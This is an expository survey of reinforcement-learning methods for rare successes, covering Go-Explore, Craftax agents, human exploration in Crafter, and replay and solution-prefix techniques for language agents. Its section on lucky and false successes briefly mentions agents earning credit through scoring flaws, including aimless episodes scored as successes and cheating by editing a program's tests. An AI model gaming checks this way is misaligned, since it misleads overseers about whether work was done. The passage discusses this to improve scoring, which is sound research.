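The weakness of any novelty bonus is that the agent has to find its own way back to the edge of what it knows. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, divide this weakness into two problems. In detachment, the agent loses track of a promising area, for example because it has used up the bonuses on the way there. In derailment, the agent is heading back to a promising area when the random actions meant for exploration knock it off course. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places reached so far and works as follows:

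1. It chooses a place from the archive, favouring the promising ones.
2. It returns there by restoring a saved copy of the game at that moment.
3. It explores from there with random actions.
4. It adds any new places to the archive. If it reached an old place with a higher score or in fewer steps, it replaces the stored route.
5. When exploration ends, it trains a policy on the best routes while adding random disturbances to the game.

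Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a small, coarse image and treats all screens that yield the same image as one place, stored as one cell in its archive.

Random actions work in the third step because the agent no longer has to repeat all the earlier steps. In the combination lock with 50 positions, an agent that always restarts from the furthest position it has reached needs about two tries per position, or 100 in all, instead of about 10¹⁵.

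The last step is necessary because a stored route is only a list of button presses, which fails as soon as the game behaves slightly differently. Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies using a technique for learning from demonstrations that starts from the end of a route and works backwards. In the first report on the method, *Go-Explore* (2019), this training failed on Montezuma's Revenge with one demonstration and succeeded with ten. The search also found a bug in the game, the "treasure room curse", that inflated scores, and the researchers had to filter out routes that used it.

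The final policies beat the average human score on all 11 of the hard games tested, including these four:

| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier method | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 19,671 | 3,282 | 12,326 |

Better-defined cells made a far greater difference. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined a cell in Montezuma's Revenge by the agent's level, room, position and keys, the average score rose to about 1.73 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. This kind of domain knowledge is easy to supply for a game with numbered rooms but much harder to supply for source code.

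An experiment with a simulated robot arm was a cleaner test of whether it helps to return to an earlier state before exploring. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, and earned a reward only when the object was in place. PPO found no rewards in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a count-based novelty bonus, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained on 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

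Most of these results depend on saving and restoring the environment exactly, which most simulators allow. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that learns a policy for returning to a chosen cell. That version can handle randomness throughout training, but the agent has to use environment steps to make each return trip.

### Worlds that change every episode

An Atari game starts nearly the same way every time, so an agent can do well by memorising a long sequence of moves. Researchers therefore turned to games that generate a new world for each episode, such as NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. In a 2021 NetHack competition, hand-written programs had a median score more than four times that of neural agents. Minecraft offers even more freedom, but both games run too slowly for most research groups to collect billions of steps.

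*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2022) introduced Crafter, a game that reduces Minecraft to a flat grid. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, finds food and fights monsters. The game records 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe, and some require others first. *Craftax* rebuilt Crafter as Craftax-Classic, which runs up to 250 times faster, so a billion steps of PPO take less than an hour on one GPU.

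The full Craftax game adds eight dungeon floors below the surface, spells, potions and a final boss. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) lists 67 achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points each, for a maximum of 226. An episode can last 100,000 steps. *The Craftax Benchmark* reports that one of the game's creators, who knew its rules thoroughly, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in one game for the first time.

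In February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reported that, to its authors' knowledge, no trained agent had got beyond the first four levels. That September, *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) described an agent that reached the sixth dungeon level and earned 162 points, or 71% of the maximum. It had learned to make armour and cast fireballs. Cornelisse trained it from random parameters with plain PPO for 20 billion steps, which would take a human player more than 120 years at about five actions a second. The network had 14 million parameters and an LSTM, a component that lets it remember earlier steps.

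Cornelisse also ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each to see how far it would get. It unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once. It placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in about 0.4%. The agent therefore could not have found most of what it eventually learned until training had changed its behaviour. Cornelisse uses "reachability" to mean how likely an updated policy is to stumble on achievements that were previously out of reach.

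### Cheap play and frequent rewards

Rewarding intermediate achievements can greatly reduce the number of episodes an agent needs to first complete a task. Suppose a task has five stages, and an agent that has mastered one stage has a 0.4% chance per episode of completing the next by luck. If each stage earns a reward, the agent needs about 250 episodes to complete each new stage for the first time, plus practice to make it reliable. If only the last stage earns a reward and the agent must complete all five by luck in one episode, it needs about 10¹² episodes.

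Cornelisse's result shows that an agent can make a lot of progress without a special exploration method when the game takes little compute to run and the next reward is usually within reach. The robot arm task met only the first condition, and PPO learned nothing there in a billion frames. Cornelisse's agent fell 64 points short, meaning it missed at least eight achievements, and it did not reach the final boss. She did not report a matching run with a novelty bonus, so a bonus might have helped the agent progress faster or further.

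Smaller comparisons on Craftax suggest that some encouragement to explore still helps. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) compared several methods over a billion steps, with five runs of each. Its method, a version of PPO with an objective based on retrying, did about as well as versions of PPO and RND that used bonuses, and better than PPO with none. One of these bonuses, the entropy bonus, only rewards the agent for varying its actions. The choice of bonus did matter when the agent got no game reward. In that setting, *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) found that agents trained with its new exploration reward unlocked more achievements in Craftax-Classic than agents trained with RND or prediction-error curiosity.

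More training does not fix every failure either. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) followed a PPO agent on Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps. After 10 billion steps, when progress was already slowing, the agent collected a diamond in 35% of episodes. It still struggled with diamonds and with growing a plant to eat at the end of training. The agent had clearly discovered diamonds but could not collect them reliably. At 10 billion steps, 69% of all its episodes ended in lava, as did 78% of the episodes in which it had found a diamond. *SCALAR* (2026) reports similar diamond rates of 35% to 40% for most of the methods it compared. It attributes these rates to the large map, which requires a longer directed search than the agent usually survives.

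Training can also stall for reasons unrelated to exploration. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues studied runs in which PPO stopped improving. They found that in some of these settings the agent was still exploring well enough, but each update relied on a limited sample of play that became a poor guide to improving the agent late in training. A novelty bonus would not address this problem. Collecting play from more copies of the environment at once kept the agent improving long after five billion steps, where an earlier method had stalled.

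### What goes with progress in people

People explore new games far more efficiently than these agents do. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play a slightly simplified Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players had never seen the game, and it showed them no goal or score. The adults took about 2,700 actions each on average and the children about 1,300. The researchers compared them with agents that had trained for a million steps, using three measures of exploration:

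- Entropy measures how varied the visited states are. It is −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s.
- Information gain rewards trying new combinations of state and action. The total for a combination tried N times is log(1 + N), so each repetition adds less than the one before.
- Empowerment measures how much control the player has over what happens next. If four actions lead to four different, predictable results, empowerment is two bits. If no action changes anything, it is zero.

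Among adults, entropy, empowerment and information gain all rose with the number of achievements a player unlocked. Among children, only entropy and empowerment did. A child can score highly on information gain by trying every action everywhere, even though most of those actions do nothing. The link between information gain and achievements is the least secure of the three. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the same experiment earlier and found no significant link in either group.

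These are correlations, and they may result partly from how the researchers define a state. Their definition includes the player's inventory, so a player who makes more tools automatically passes through more states and has higher entropy. Training an agent to seek empowerment would test whether empowerment drives progress, but Lidayan and colleagues did not try this because calculating empowerment at scale requires too much computation.

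Adults got further than NovelD and APT, the two kinds of agent that trained only on exploration rewards. NovelD used RND to detect the border between familiar and new territory, and did about as well as the children on everything except map coverage. APT earned reward for entropy but ended with lower entropy than the other trained agents. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that both kinds pursued meaningless variation, much as a curious agent watches static. Both judged novelty from everything on the screen, whereas the researchers' measure counted only what the player was facing, what it carried and whether its health or supplies had improved. A third kind of agent, rewarded for each achievement, matched the adults on achievements per episode.

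The adults could also use what they already knew about the world. For example, they could guess that an axe cuts wood, which the agents had to discover.

### From games to language agents

A language agent starts with much of that human knowledge, which can replace a lot of blind search. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents in a new Minecraft world and told them only to defeat the dragon at the end of the game. The agents wrote and debugged their own programs to control the players, and won without any training during the run. A random agent would have had essentially no chance of completing the thousands of dependent steps required.

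The same run took 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. At a success rate of 0.5%, an agent would need on average 200 such episodes, or more than seven months of play, for one success. Running episodes in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes another Minecraft test, which lasted 141 hours. In *Training artificial electric fish in under a minute*, Cornelisse (2026) says that fast simulation with simple reinforcement learning needs a clear objective, an accurate model of the environment and lots of samples. Long tasks for language agents seldom provide enough samples, so the 20-billion-step recipe does not transfer directly.

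Intermediate rewards should help other multi-step agents too, provided that reaching one milestone helps the agent reach the next. In Craftax, an agent must make a stone pickaxe before it can mine iron, so rewarding the pickaxe encourages a step the agent needs for its next achievement. Passing some of a program's tests often doesn't bring it closer to a working solution. In Manufactoria, for example, useless factories could pass many of the tests.

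Novelty bonuses need more adaptation for language agents. Counting exact states is useless, and a prediction-error bonus could reward an agent for reading timestamps or random web pages. Researchers have begun to try novelty bonuses on language models, and, as with Go-Explore's cells, they must decide which differences between two situations should count. For a coding agent, one might describe a situation by the files the agent has changed and the tests that pass, and ignore the wording of its notes.

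Returning to a promising point is practical for only some language agents. A developer can save a copy of a partly repaired software project and start several new attempts from it, much as Go-Explore restores a game, but nobody can restore a live website to its earlier state or take back an email. Even where saving works, the agent needs a way to recognise which partial repairs are promising. In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore used room numbers and the score to identify promising states.

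## Training trials that reuse successful episodes

Go-Explore stored the best routes it found and later trained a policy on them. Developers can do something similar with a language agent's successful episodes. Standard GRPO uses each episode for one update and then discards it, which is wasteful if the episode was the only success in 200 attempts. Episodes also take a lot of resources to collect. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search agent that attempts 128 questions eight times each, with up to five searches per attempt, so a single update can take more than 5,000 searches.

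### Fine-tuning on successes alone

In the simplest way to reuse successes, the agent attempts each task several times, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate the successful episodes, then repeats the process with the improved model. This method needs no groups or advantages. STaR applied it to reasoning problems in 2022, and *TrajEvolve* (2026) lists ReST, ReST-EM and RAFT, all from 2023, as methods that collect, filter and reuse a model's own episodes. The general idea, expert iteration, is older and comes from game-playing programs.

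Imitating successes raises the success rate because good approaches are more common among the successes than among all attempts. Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug in one of two ways. It uses the better approach in 10% of its attempts and succeeds in 20% of those. It uses the worse approach in the other 90% and succeeds in 1% of those. Its overall success rate is 2.9%, but 69% of its successes come from the better approach. A model that exactly copied the mix of approaches in those successes would succeed 14% of the time, and a second round of imitation would raise that to nearly 20%.

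In this simple picture the model learns only which approach to choose, and one round of imitation changes its success rate from p to

p + V / p

V is the variance of the approaches' success rates, weighted by how often the agent uses each approach. The gain is zero if every approach has the same success rate. The agent's overall success rate can't exceed that of the best approach, here 20%, unless practice makes the agent better at carrying it out.

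Easy tasks soon dominate the data. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time on each of 50 tasks and 0.5% of the time on each of 50 others. With 16 attempts per task, it collects about 400 successes on the easy tasks and four on the hard ones, so 99% of the training data covers tasks it can already do. Keeping at most one success per task reduces that share only to about 93%. *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related remedy, drawing its training batches evenly across questions. Balancing the data doesn't add successes on the hard tasks, so the agent also needs to attempt those tasks more often.

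Fine-tuning on successes can still help a lot when the starting model has much to learn about its environment. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,756 tasks in business software, such as customer-record systems, and checks the results in the underlying databases. A general vision-language model with 32 billion parameters completed 24.0% of the tasks. Fine-tuning on agents' successful episodes raised this to 50.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 56.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating successes, as it did for the weaker of Hou and colleagues' two models.

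### A stored success for a group of failures

A replay buffer, which stores past episodes, lets a developer reuse successes within GRPO. *ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) did this for an agent that operates a desktop computer, taking screenshots as input and responding with mouse and keyboard actions. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications. One task is to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. The starting model was UI-Tars-1.5, which has seven billion parameters.

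ARPO adds one rule to GRPO:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times, in parallel virtual machines.
2. Each successful episode goes into the buffer under the name of its task.
3. If all eight attempts fail and the buffer holds a success for that task, the stored success replaces one of the failures, chosen at random.
4. When the buffer is full, the oldest episodes make way for new ones.

The replacement gives an all-fail group one success among its eight episodes, so the stored success gets an advantage of +2.65. If the agent's success rate on a task stayed at one in 16 for the 15 passes that Lu and colleagues made through their tasks, about six of the task's 15 groups would contain a success without the buffer, and 13 or 14 would with it.

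Lu and colleagues tested two starting models. They also used a stricter way of scoring, which removes some false successes.

| Training | UI-Tars-1.5 | UI-Tars-1.5, strict scoring | Older UI-Tars | Older UI-Tars, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| GRPO | 26.0% | 20.9% | 18.3% | 16.4% |
| GRPO with the buffer | 29.9% | 23.8% | 20.4% | 18.0% |

Scores were higher with the buffer in all four comparisons, but the size of its benefit is uncertain. The rise from 26.0% to 29.9% is about 14 tasks. Another comparison in the same paper lists ARPO at 27.3%, which would reduce the advantage to about five tasks. The 128 training tasks were also part of the benchmark, so the scores partly measure performance on tasks the agent had practised.

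In a separate experiment that avoided this overlap, Lu and colleagues trained an agent on 32 tasks and tested it on those and 96 others. On the training tasks, success rose from 43.8% to 68.8% with GRPO and to 81.3% with the buffer. On the other tasks, it fell from 55.2% to 52.1% with GRPO but rose to 56.3% with the buffer. With the buffer, the agent therefore solved 12 more of the 32 training tasks than it had before training, but only one more of the other 96, which suggests that replay taught it little that carried over to new tasks.

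Lu and colleagues also filtered out most tasks on which the agent almost never succeeded. Before training, they had the starting model attempt every OSWorld task 16 times and kept only the 128 tasks it solved at least once. A task with a 20% success rate has a 97% chance of passing this filter, and one with a 0.5% success rate has an 8% chance. They report that training on the filtered tasks gave higher rewards than training on the full set, but this is partly because the filtered tasks are easier.

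This kind of buffer can't supply a first success. *UI-Mem* (2026), a paper on phone-operating agents, criticizes replay in general for not helping with new tasks, especially early in training when successes are rare. ARPO's rule has still spread, and *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) also describes replacing one failure with a stored success.

Lu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on successes alone, using the same tasks and number of attempts. The model scored 21.8%, slightly below its 23.5% before this training. The difference of about six tasks may be due to chance, but there was no sign of the large gain that Mo and colleagues found. Imitating a few more successes probably added little because UI-Tars had already learned to operate a computer. Fine-tuning on successes also ignores failures, whereas GRPO makes the actions in them less likely.

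In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train software-repair agents by saving the state of the environment at selected decisions. They later restore a state, have the agent take a different action and let it continue to the end. The difference between the two final rewards becomes the advantage of the original decision. With the same hardware and training time, a 14-billion-parameter agent solved 41.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% when trained with GRPO. The method improves credit assignment for an agent that sometimes succeeds, but if the original episode and the alternative both fail, the advantage is zero.

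### Replaying successes in every update

ARPO uses its buffer only when a whole group fails. In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead add old successes to every group. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 400 steps, had it answer each question 64 times and stored the correct answers. They then restarted training from the original model, with 16 new answers and two stored ones in each group.

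The second run matched the first run's best score on the AIME 2024 competition, 38.2%, after 135 steps instead of 380, and went on to reach 39.9%. On another competition, AMC 2023, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.2%. The 135 steps don't include the first run, so RLEP did not reduce the total computation needed for training. It would save steps for a developer who has to repeat a run anyway, for example after fixing an error in the training setup.

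Zhang and colleagues also tried replaying failures along with the successes, but found no measurable benefit. They suggest that there are too many ways to be wrong, so making an old mistake less likely does little for a model that now makes different ones.

In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1 8B on mathematics problems, few of which it could solve. Ordinary training on fresh answers collapsed, but when they replayed the correct answers the model had found by luck early on, training stayed stable and rewards rose. This is a simple form of bootstrapping from successes, though each problem took only a single written answer. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math 7B gained less, averaging 48.3% on six mathematics tests with replay and 45.3% without.

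Self-imitation learning, which Oh and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets the agent decide how much it still has to learn from an old episode. It compares the reward R that followed an old action with V, the reward the agent now expects from the same situation, and pushes the action's probability up in proportion to

max(R − V, 0)

If the agent's estimated chance of success is 5%, an old success gets a weight of 0.95. Once the estimate rises to 90%, the same episode gets a weight of 0.1. Episodes whose return is no higher than the agent's current estimate get a weight of zero, so the agent stops imitating them.

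In *Match or Replay*, Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal (2026) use a simpler version of self-imitation for sparse rewards. Their agents replay whole successful episodes at random, without comparing them against expected reward. In mazes and a three-dimensional test world, these agents learned faster and succeeded more often than agents trained with earlier self-imitation methods. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that reusing old episodes this way introduces some bias.

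*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Tencent Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) adapts self-imitation to language agents in a method called SPEAR. GRPO has no value function to predict V, so SPEAR uses the median of recent groups' average rewards as its baseline. An old episode contributes to training only if its reward exceeded its own group's average when the agent produced it and also exceeds this newer baseline. SPEAR gives replay a small weight at first and increases it during training. It also adds a reward for using tools, which shrinks over time.

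The team tested SPEAR with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the household tasks of ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The untrained model succeeded on 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 5.2% of WebShop tasks, so this trial is among the closest to the problem of rare success. The table shows success rates for four ways of training. Dr.BoT is the team's collection of improvements to GRPO, and GiGPO is the variant that compares steps taken from the same situation.

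| Training method | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with SPEAR | WebShop | WebShop with SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 88.9% | 56.8% | 77.5% |
| Dr.BoT with GRPO | 79.1% | 87.7% | 62.9% | 76.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 91.2% | 67.4% | 79.3% |
| Dr.BoT with GiGPO | 90.6% | 93.2% | 68.8% | 81.1% |

On ALFWorld, the gain from SPEAR shrank from 16 points to under three when it was added to stronger methods. On WebShop, the gain stayed above 11 points with every method. When added to GRPO, SPEAR helped most on ALFWorld tasks that involve cooling an object, examining one or handling two, with gains of 26 to 29 points. On the two-object tasks, where the untrained model scored zero, success rose from 53.5% with GRPO alone to 79.1% with SPEAR added. SPEAR changes several things at once, so these figures do not isolate the effect of self-imitation.

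### What the update does to an old success

The mathematics behind GRPO assumes that the current policy produced the episodes it learns from. An episode from an older version of the agent, or from a stronger model, is off-policy. The standard correction weights each token by a probability ratio:

w = (token's probability under the current policy) / (its probability under the policy that wrote it)

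If the current policy is half as likely to write a token as the old one was, the token counts half as much. An exact correction for a whole episode would multiply these ratios across all its tokens, but the product quickly becomes unusable. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% less likely, the product is about 0.00004. GRPO therefore approximates the correction by applying each token's own ratio to that token.

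GRPO also clips the ratio, so that one update can't change the policy too much. ARPO stops pushing up the probability of an action from a success once the action's ratio passes 1.3. The table shows how strongly a replayed success pushes up the probability of an action that had a 50% chance when the agent first took it, where 1 is the push on an action whose probability hasn't changed.

| Probability now | Ratio | With ratio and clipping | Ratio left out | ExGRPO |
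|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.7 |

The usual correction scales each action's update by w, the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the episode was recorded. An action that the agent has nearly stopped taking therefore gets almost no update, though it is often the one that replay most needs to restore. Zhan and colleagues point out that ARPO and RLEP omit the correction. Both treat an old success as if the current policy had just produced it. A forgotten action then gets a full-sized update, but the updates no longer follow the direction that raises average reward fastest. ExGRPO keeps the ratio but passes it through w / (w + 0.1), which gives the most weight in the update to actions that have become about ten times less likely.

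No version of the ratio corrects for a buffer that stores only successes. Suppose one approach works one time in ten by luck and another works six times in ten. A stored success from either has a reward of 1, and the buffer doesn't record how often each approach failed. That information has to come from fresh episodes. The problem is smaller in environments where the same actions always have the same result, because an agent that repeats a successful episode exactly will succeed again.

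Old episodes also lose value as the agent changes. Ma and colleagues derive a limit on how many fresh episodes a set of n old ones is worth:

effective number ≤ n × e^(−KL)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from the old one. At a divergence of 3, a hundred old episodes are worth at most about five fresh ones. Ma and colleagues assume that the divergence grows steadily with the number of updates, which is a rough approximation. They multiply each episode's chance of replay by a factor that shrinks exponentially with its age.

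They compared this with ordinary prioritised replay, which favours episodes with large rewards regardless of age. The tests covered eight kinds of task and used models of up to seven billion parameters. Ordinary prioritised replay consistently made results worse. Relative to training without replay, replay with the age factor improved results by 46% on a search task and by 367% on Sokoban, where the score was 4.7 times as high.

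Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on mathematics in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*. They delete episodes older than a fixed age, keep all the fresh episodes in every batch and favour old ones with large advantages. A lone success in its group has a large advantage, so it gets high priority for replay. Their method beat both plain GRPO and simple replay on models of three sizes.

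An age limit suits an agent that succeeds regularly. At a success rate of 0.5%, only about one in 25 of a task's groups contains a success. If the buffer drops episodes before the next success is likely, it will often have nothing to replay for the tasks where replay is most needed. A developer could set the age limit per task and keep the last success on a hard task until a newer one arrives.

The earlier *ArCHer* (2024) used a value function to train a language agent on a city-guessing game, and found that learning was unstable when the buffer held only the latest 48 episodes. Larger buffers made learning steadier, but increasing their size beyond a certain point made no difference. A value function can learn from old episodes more easily than GRPO can, because it predicts what follows from an action regardless of which policy chose it. Yang and colleagues consider combining value functions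 with off-policy data one of the least explored options for language models.

How much old data to use also depends on how much time and compute it takes to produce new data. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* finds that training only on new episodes is a poor choice when producing them takes a lot of either. *ReFlow* (2026) warns that replay alone does not guarantee better training, even though it reduces the number of new episodes required. The case for reuse should be stronger for long agent tasks, where one episode can take many minutes, than for mathematics, but most of the careful comparisons come from mathematics.

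### Copying a few successes too often

An agent that seldom succeeds has few successful episodes to replay, and repeating them can make it settle on one solution too early. The Youtu-Agent Team saw this when they applied ordinary self-imitation to a 32-billion-parameter model that could run code. The model overfitted to the few successes in its buffer. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, collapsed before it had learned to use the code tool well, and it stopped exploring.

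One remedy is SPEAR's gradual schedule. The other is to exclude tokens that the model already writes with high confidence and that would receive a large push from the update. With both remedies, the same model improved steadily on AIME 2025.

Without a tool reward, the model wrote faulty code, got error messages and soon went back to reasoning in text alone. With a permanent reward, it made so many tool calls that it ran out of room before giving an answer, and accuracy fell. The team therefore put this reward on a schedule too, reducing it as training went on.

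Limiting the share of old episodes is simpler. Zhan and colleagues compared three mixtures for ExGRPO and got the best results when half of each batch came from replay. With 75% replay, the model did worse than with none. *MobileRL* (2025), which trains phone-operating agents, also caps the share of old successes in each batch. Sun and colleagues saw the same trade-off on the Manufactoria puzzles, where reusing successes made the sudden rise come earlier but slowed the learning after it.

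These limits apply to the batch as a whole, so a single task can still replay one episode too often. Under ARPO's rule, if the agent solves a task once and then keeps failing it, the same episode returns in group after group, with an advantage of +2.65 each time. RLEP required at least two different correct answers per question. An agent with a 0.5% success rate needs 400 attempts on average to collect two, so this safeguard is hard to apply to long tasks.

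### Lucky and false successes

A lucky guess affects only one update in ordinary GRPO, but it can affect many if it is stored in a buffer and reused. Zhan and colleagues call this a snowball effect. One of their models began adding pointless blocks of code to its mathematics answers, and they traced this to stored answers that had happened to be correct.

To find a way to screen the buffer, they had a larger model judge the reasoning behind correct answers. Answers with sound reasoning had lower entropy on average, meaning the model being trained had been more certain of each word. ExGRPO therefore replays the stored answer with the lowest entropy for each question. On validation problems, this did better than replaying a random stored answer, which did only slightly better than no replay.

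For most models, Zhan and colleagues also delayed replay until at least 35% of the answers in a batch were correct, so that fewer stored answers would be correct by luck. Neither safeguard suits an agent that seldom succeeds. Such an agent may never reach 35% without replay, which is why Zhan and colleagues dropped the condition for Llama-3.1 8B. It may also have too few successes to choose the best among them. On the study's hardest questions, even the soundly reasoned answers tended to have high entropy.

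A false success comes from a flaw in the scoring. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the right response is to declare failure. Lu and colleagues note that when an agent ran out of steps, earlier evaluations replaced its last action with a declaration of failure. An agent that wandered aimlessly until the limit would therefore get credit for every impossible task. Their strict scoring removes this substitution, and the starting model's score fell from 23.5% to 18.2%, or by about 20 tasks. A buffer filled under the earlier rule could have stored aimless episodes as examples to imitate.

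An entropy filter would not reliably catch such an episode, or deliberate cheating such as editing a program's tests, because an agent can be quite certain of a trick that works every time. A more reliable remedy is to correct the scoring rule and rescore the stored episodes, which requires keeping enough of each episode's final state to check it.

### Rewarding resemblance to past successes

Instead of copying old successes, a developer can use them to score new episodes. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, did this for robots. They train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell whether a situation and the action taken in it came from a successful or a failed episode. If f is the classifier's estimate of the probability that they came from a success, each step earns

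reward = outcome reward + λ × log(f / (1 − f))

λ sets the weight of the second part, and a limit keeps that part from growing too large in either direction. If reaching for a bowl is ten times as common in successes as in failures, f is 10/11 and the logarithm is about +2.3. If opening an irrelevant drawer is ten times as common in failures, it is −2.3. A failed episode that reached the bowl can now score higher than one that never came near it. The classifier keeps learning as new successes and failures arrive.

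Tsao and colleagues prove that in an environment where an action taken in a given state always has the same result, any policy that maximizes total reward, including the extra reward, also succeeds as often as possible. Hand-written partial credit, such as the share of tests passed in Manufactoria, has no such guarantee. The proof uses exact counts of past visits, so it does not strictly cover a trained classifier, which can make mistakes.

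In simulation, the method raised a large robot model's success rate from 10–30% to 90% in about half as many steps as training with outcome reward alone. On three tasks in a simulated kitchen, it reached about 90% success, while the other methods tested, including Random Network Distillation's novelty bonus, produced no improvement. It also trained a real robot arm to above 80% success on three tasks, including two on which training with outcome reward alone had failed.

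Further tests by Tsao and colleagues help explain the gains. On seven simulated tasks, having the agent imitate its successful episodes directly worked less well than using them to define a reward. The agent also learned more slowly when they mixed successes into the classifier's examples of failure, which weakened the penalty for unpromising steps. This is consistent with the RLEP result that replaying failures does not help, because RLEP made particular old mistakes less likely, while the classifier uses failures to identify which steps set successes apart.

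Like a replay buffer, the method needs a first success. Until then, the classifier has no positive examples and can't distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones. In the version that Tsao and colleagues analyse, the reward penalises a step that appears in no past episode as much as one that appears only in failures, so it also discourages untried actions. When they trained an agent that started with a success rate of zero, they gave it 200 successful demonstrations.

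Tsao and colleagues tested only robots and suggest language models as future work. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) applies a related idea to language agents, giving credit to steps in failed episodes that closely resemble steps in successful ones. Resemblance is harder to judge between texts than between robot arm positions. Two commands can look alike but have opposite effects, and a classifier with only a few successes to learn from may treat phrases that appeared in them by chance as signs of success.

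## Training trials that help the agent reach a first success

Replaying successes can't help with a task that the agent has never completed. A developer who has a solution from another source, such as a person or a stronger model, can use it to help the agent reach a first success. The agent must then learn to succeed without the solution, because it won't have it after training.

The solution can serve as a hint in the prompt, as an example episode in the training batch or as a source of starting points close to the goal. The trials below that test hints all use mathematics problems with a single written answer, for which reference solutions are plentiful. The other trials use agents that operate computers, phones and simulated robots.

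### Solution prefixes

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard mathematics problems, each of which it had failed 128 times. They took a short opening part, called a prefix, from each problem's written solution. They tried several lengths and kept the shortest prefix from which the model reached the right answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt contained the problem, the prefix and an instruction to complete the solution from there.

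Each problem appeared in training both with and without its prefix. GRPO reinforced only the text that the model wrote after the prefix, so it did not train the model to write the prefix. The prefix helps because it makes mixed groups, which contain both a success and a failure, more common. For example, if it raises the success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 10%, the share of groups of eight that are mixed rises from 4% to 57%.

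The table gives scores without any prefix. HMMT 2025 is a mathematics competition that was not part of the training.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, at least once in 16 | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Reward, bare problems only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Reward, with and without prefixes | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Imitation of the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
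| Imitation of the prefix and a successful ending by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% |

The model could solve at least some of these problems despite the 128 failures, and training with reward alone raised its success rate from 0.6% to 13.6%. Prefixes added only two percentage points, but they had a larger effect on the number of problems the model solved at least once. With 16 attempts at each of the 256 problems, that number rose by about 25.

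Training the model to imitate the human-written solutions worked much worse than training it on reward alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to style, because those solutions look little like the model's own long reasoning.

Without prefixes, adding 256 easier problems cut the share of hard problems solved in 16 attempts from 32.9% to 23.8%. With prefixes, the share stayed at 38.9%. A similar remedy did work on Prakash and Buvanesh's graphs.

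### Why practice with a prefix carries over

Training a model to finish half-solved problems can also help it solve them from the start. Qu and colleagues explain this transfer by dividing a solution into reaching a promising position and finishing from it. A model given only the bare problem must do both in the same attempt to earn a reward.

Suppose the model reaches a promising position in 2% of its attempts and finishes from there 2% of the time, so it succeeds once in 2,500 attempts. If practice with the prefix raises its chance of finishing to 50%, it succeeds once in 100 attempts without the prefix, even though it is no better at reaching that position. Ordinary training can then reinforce the openings that lead to success.

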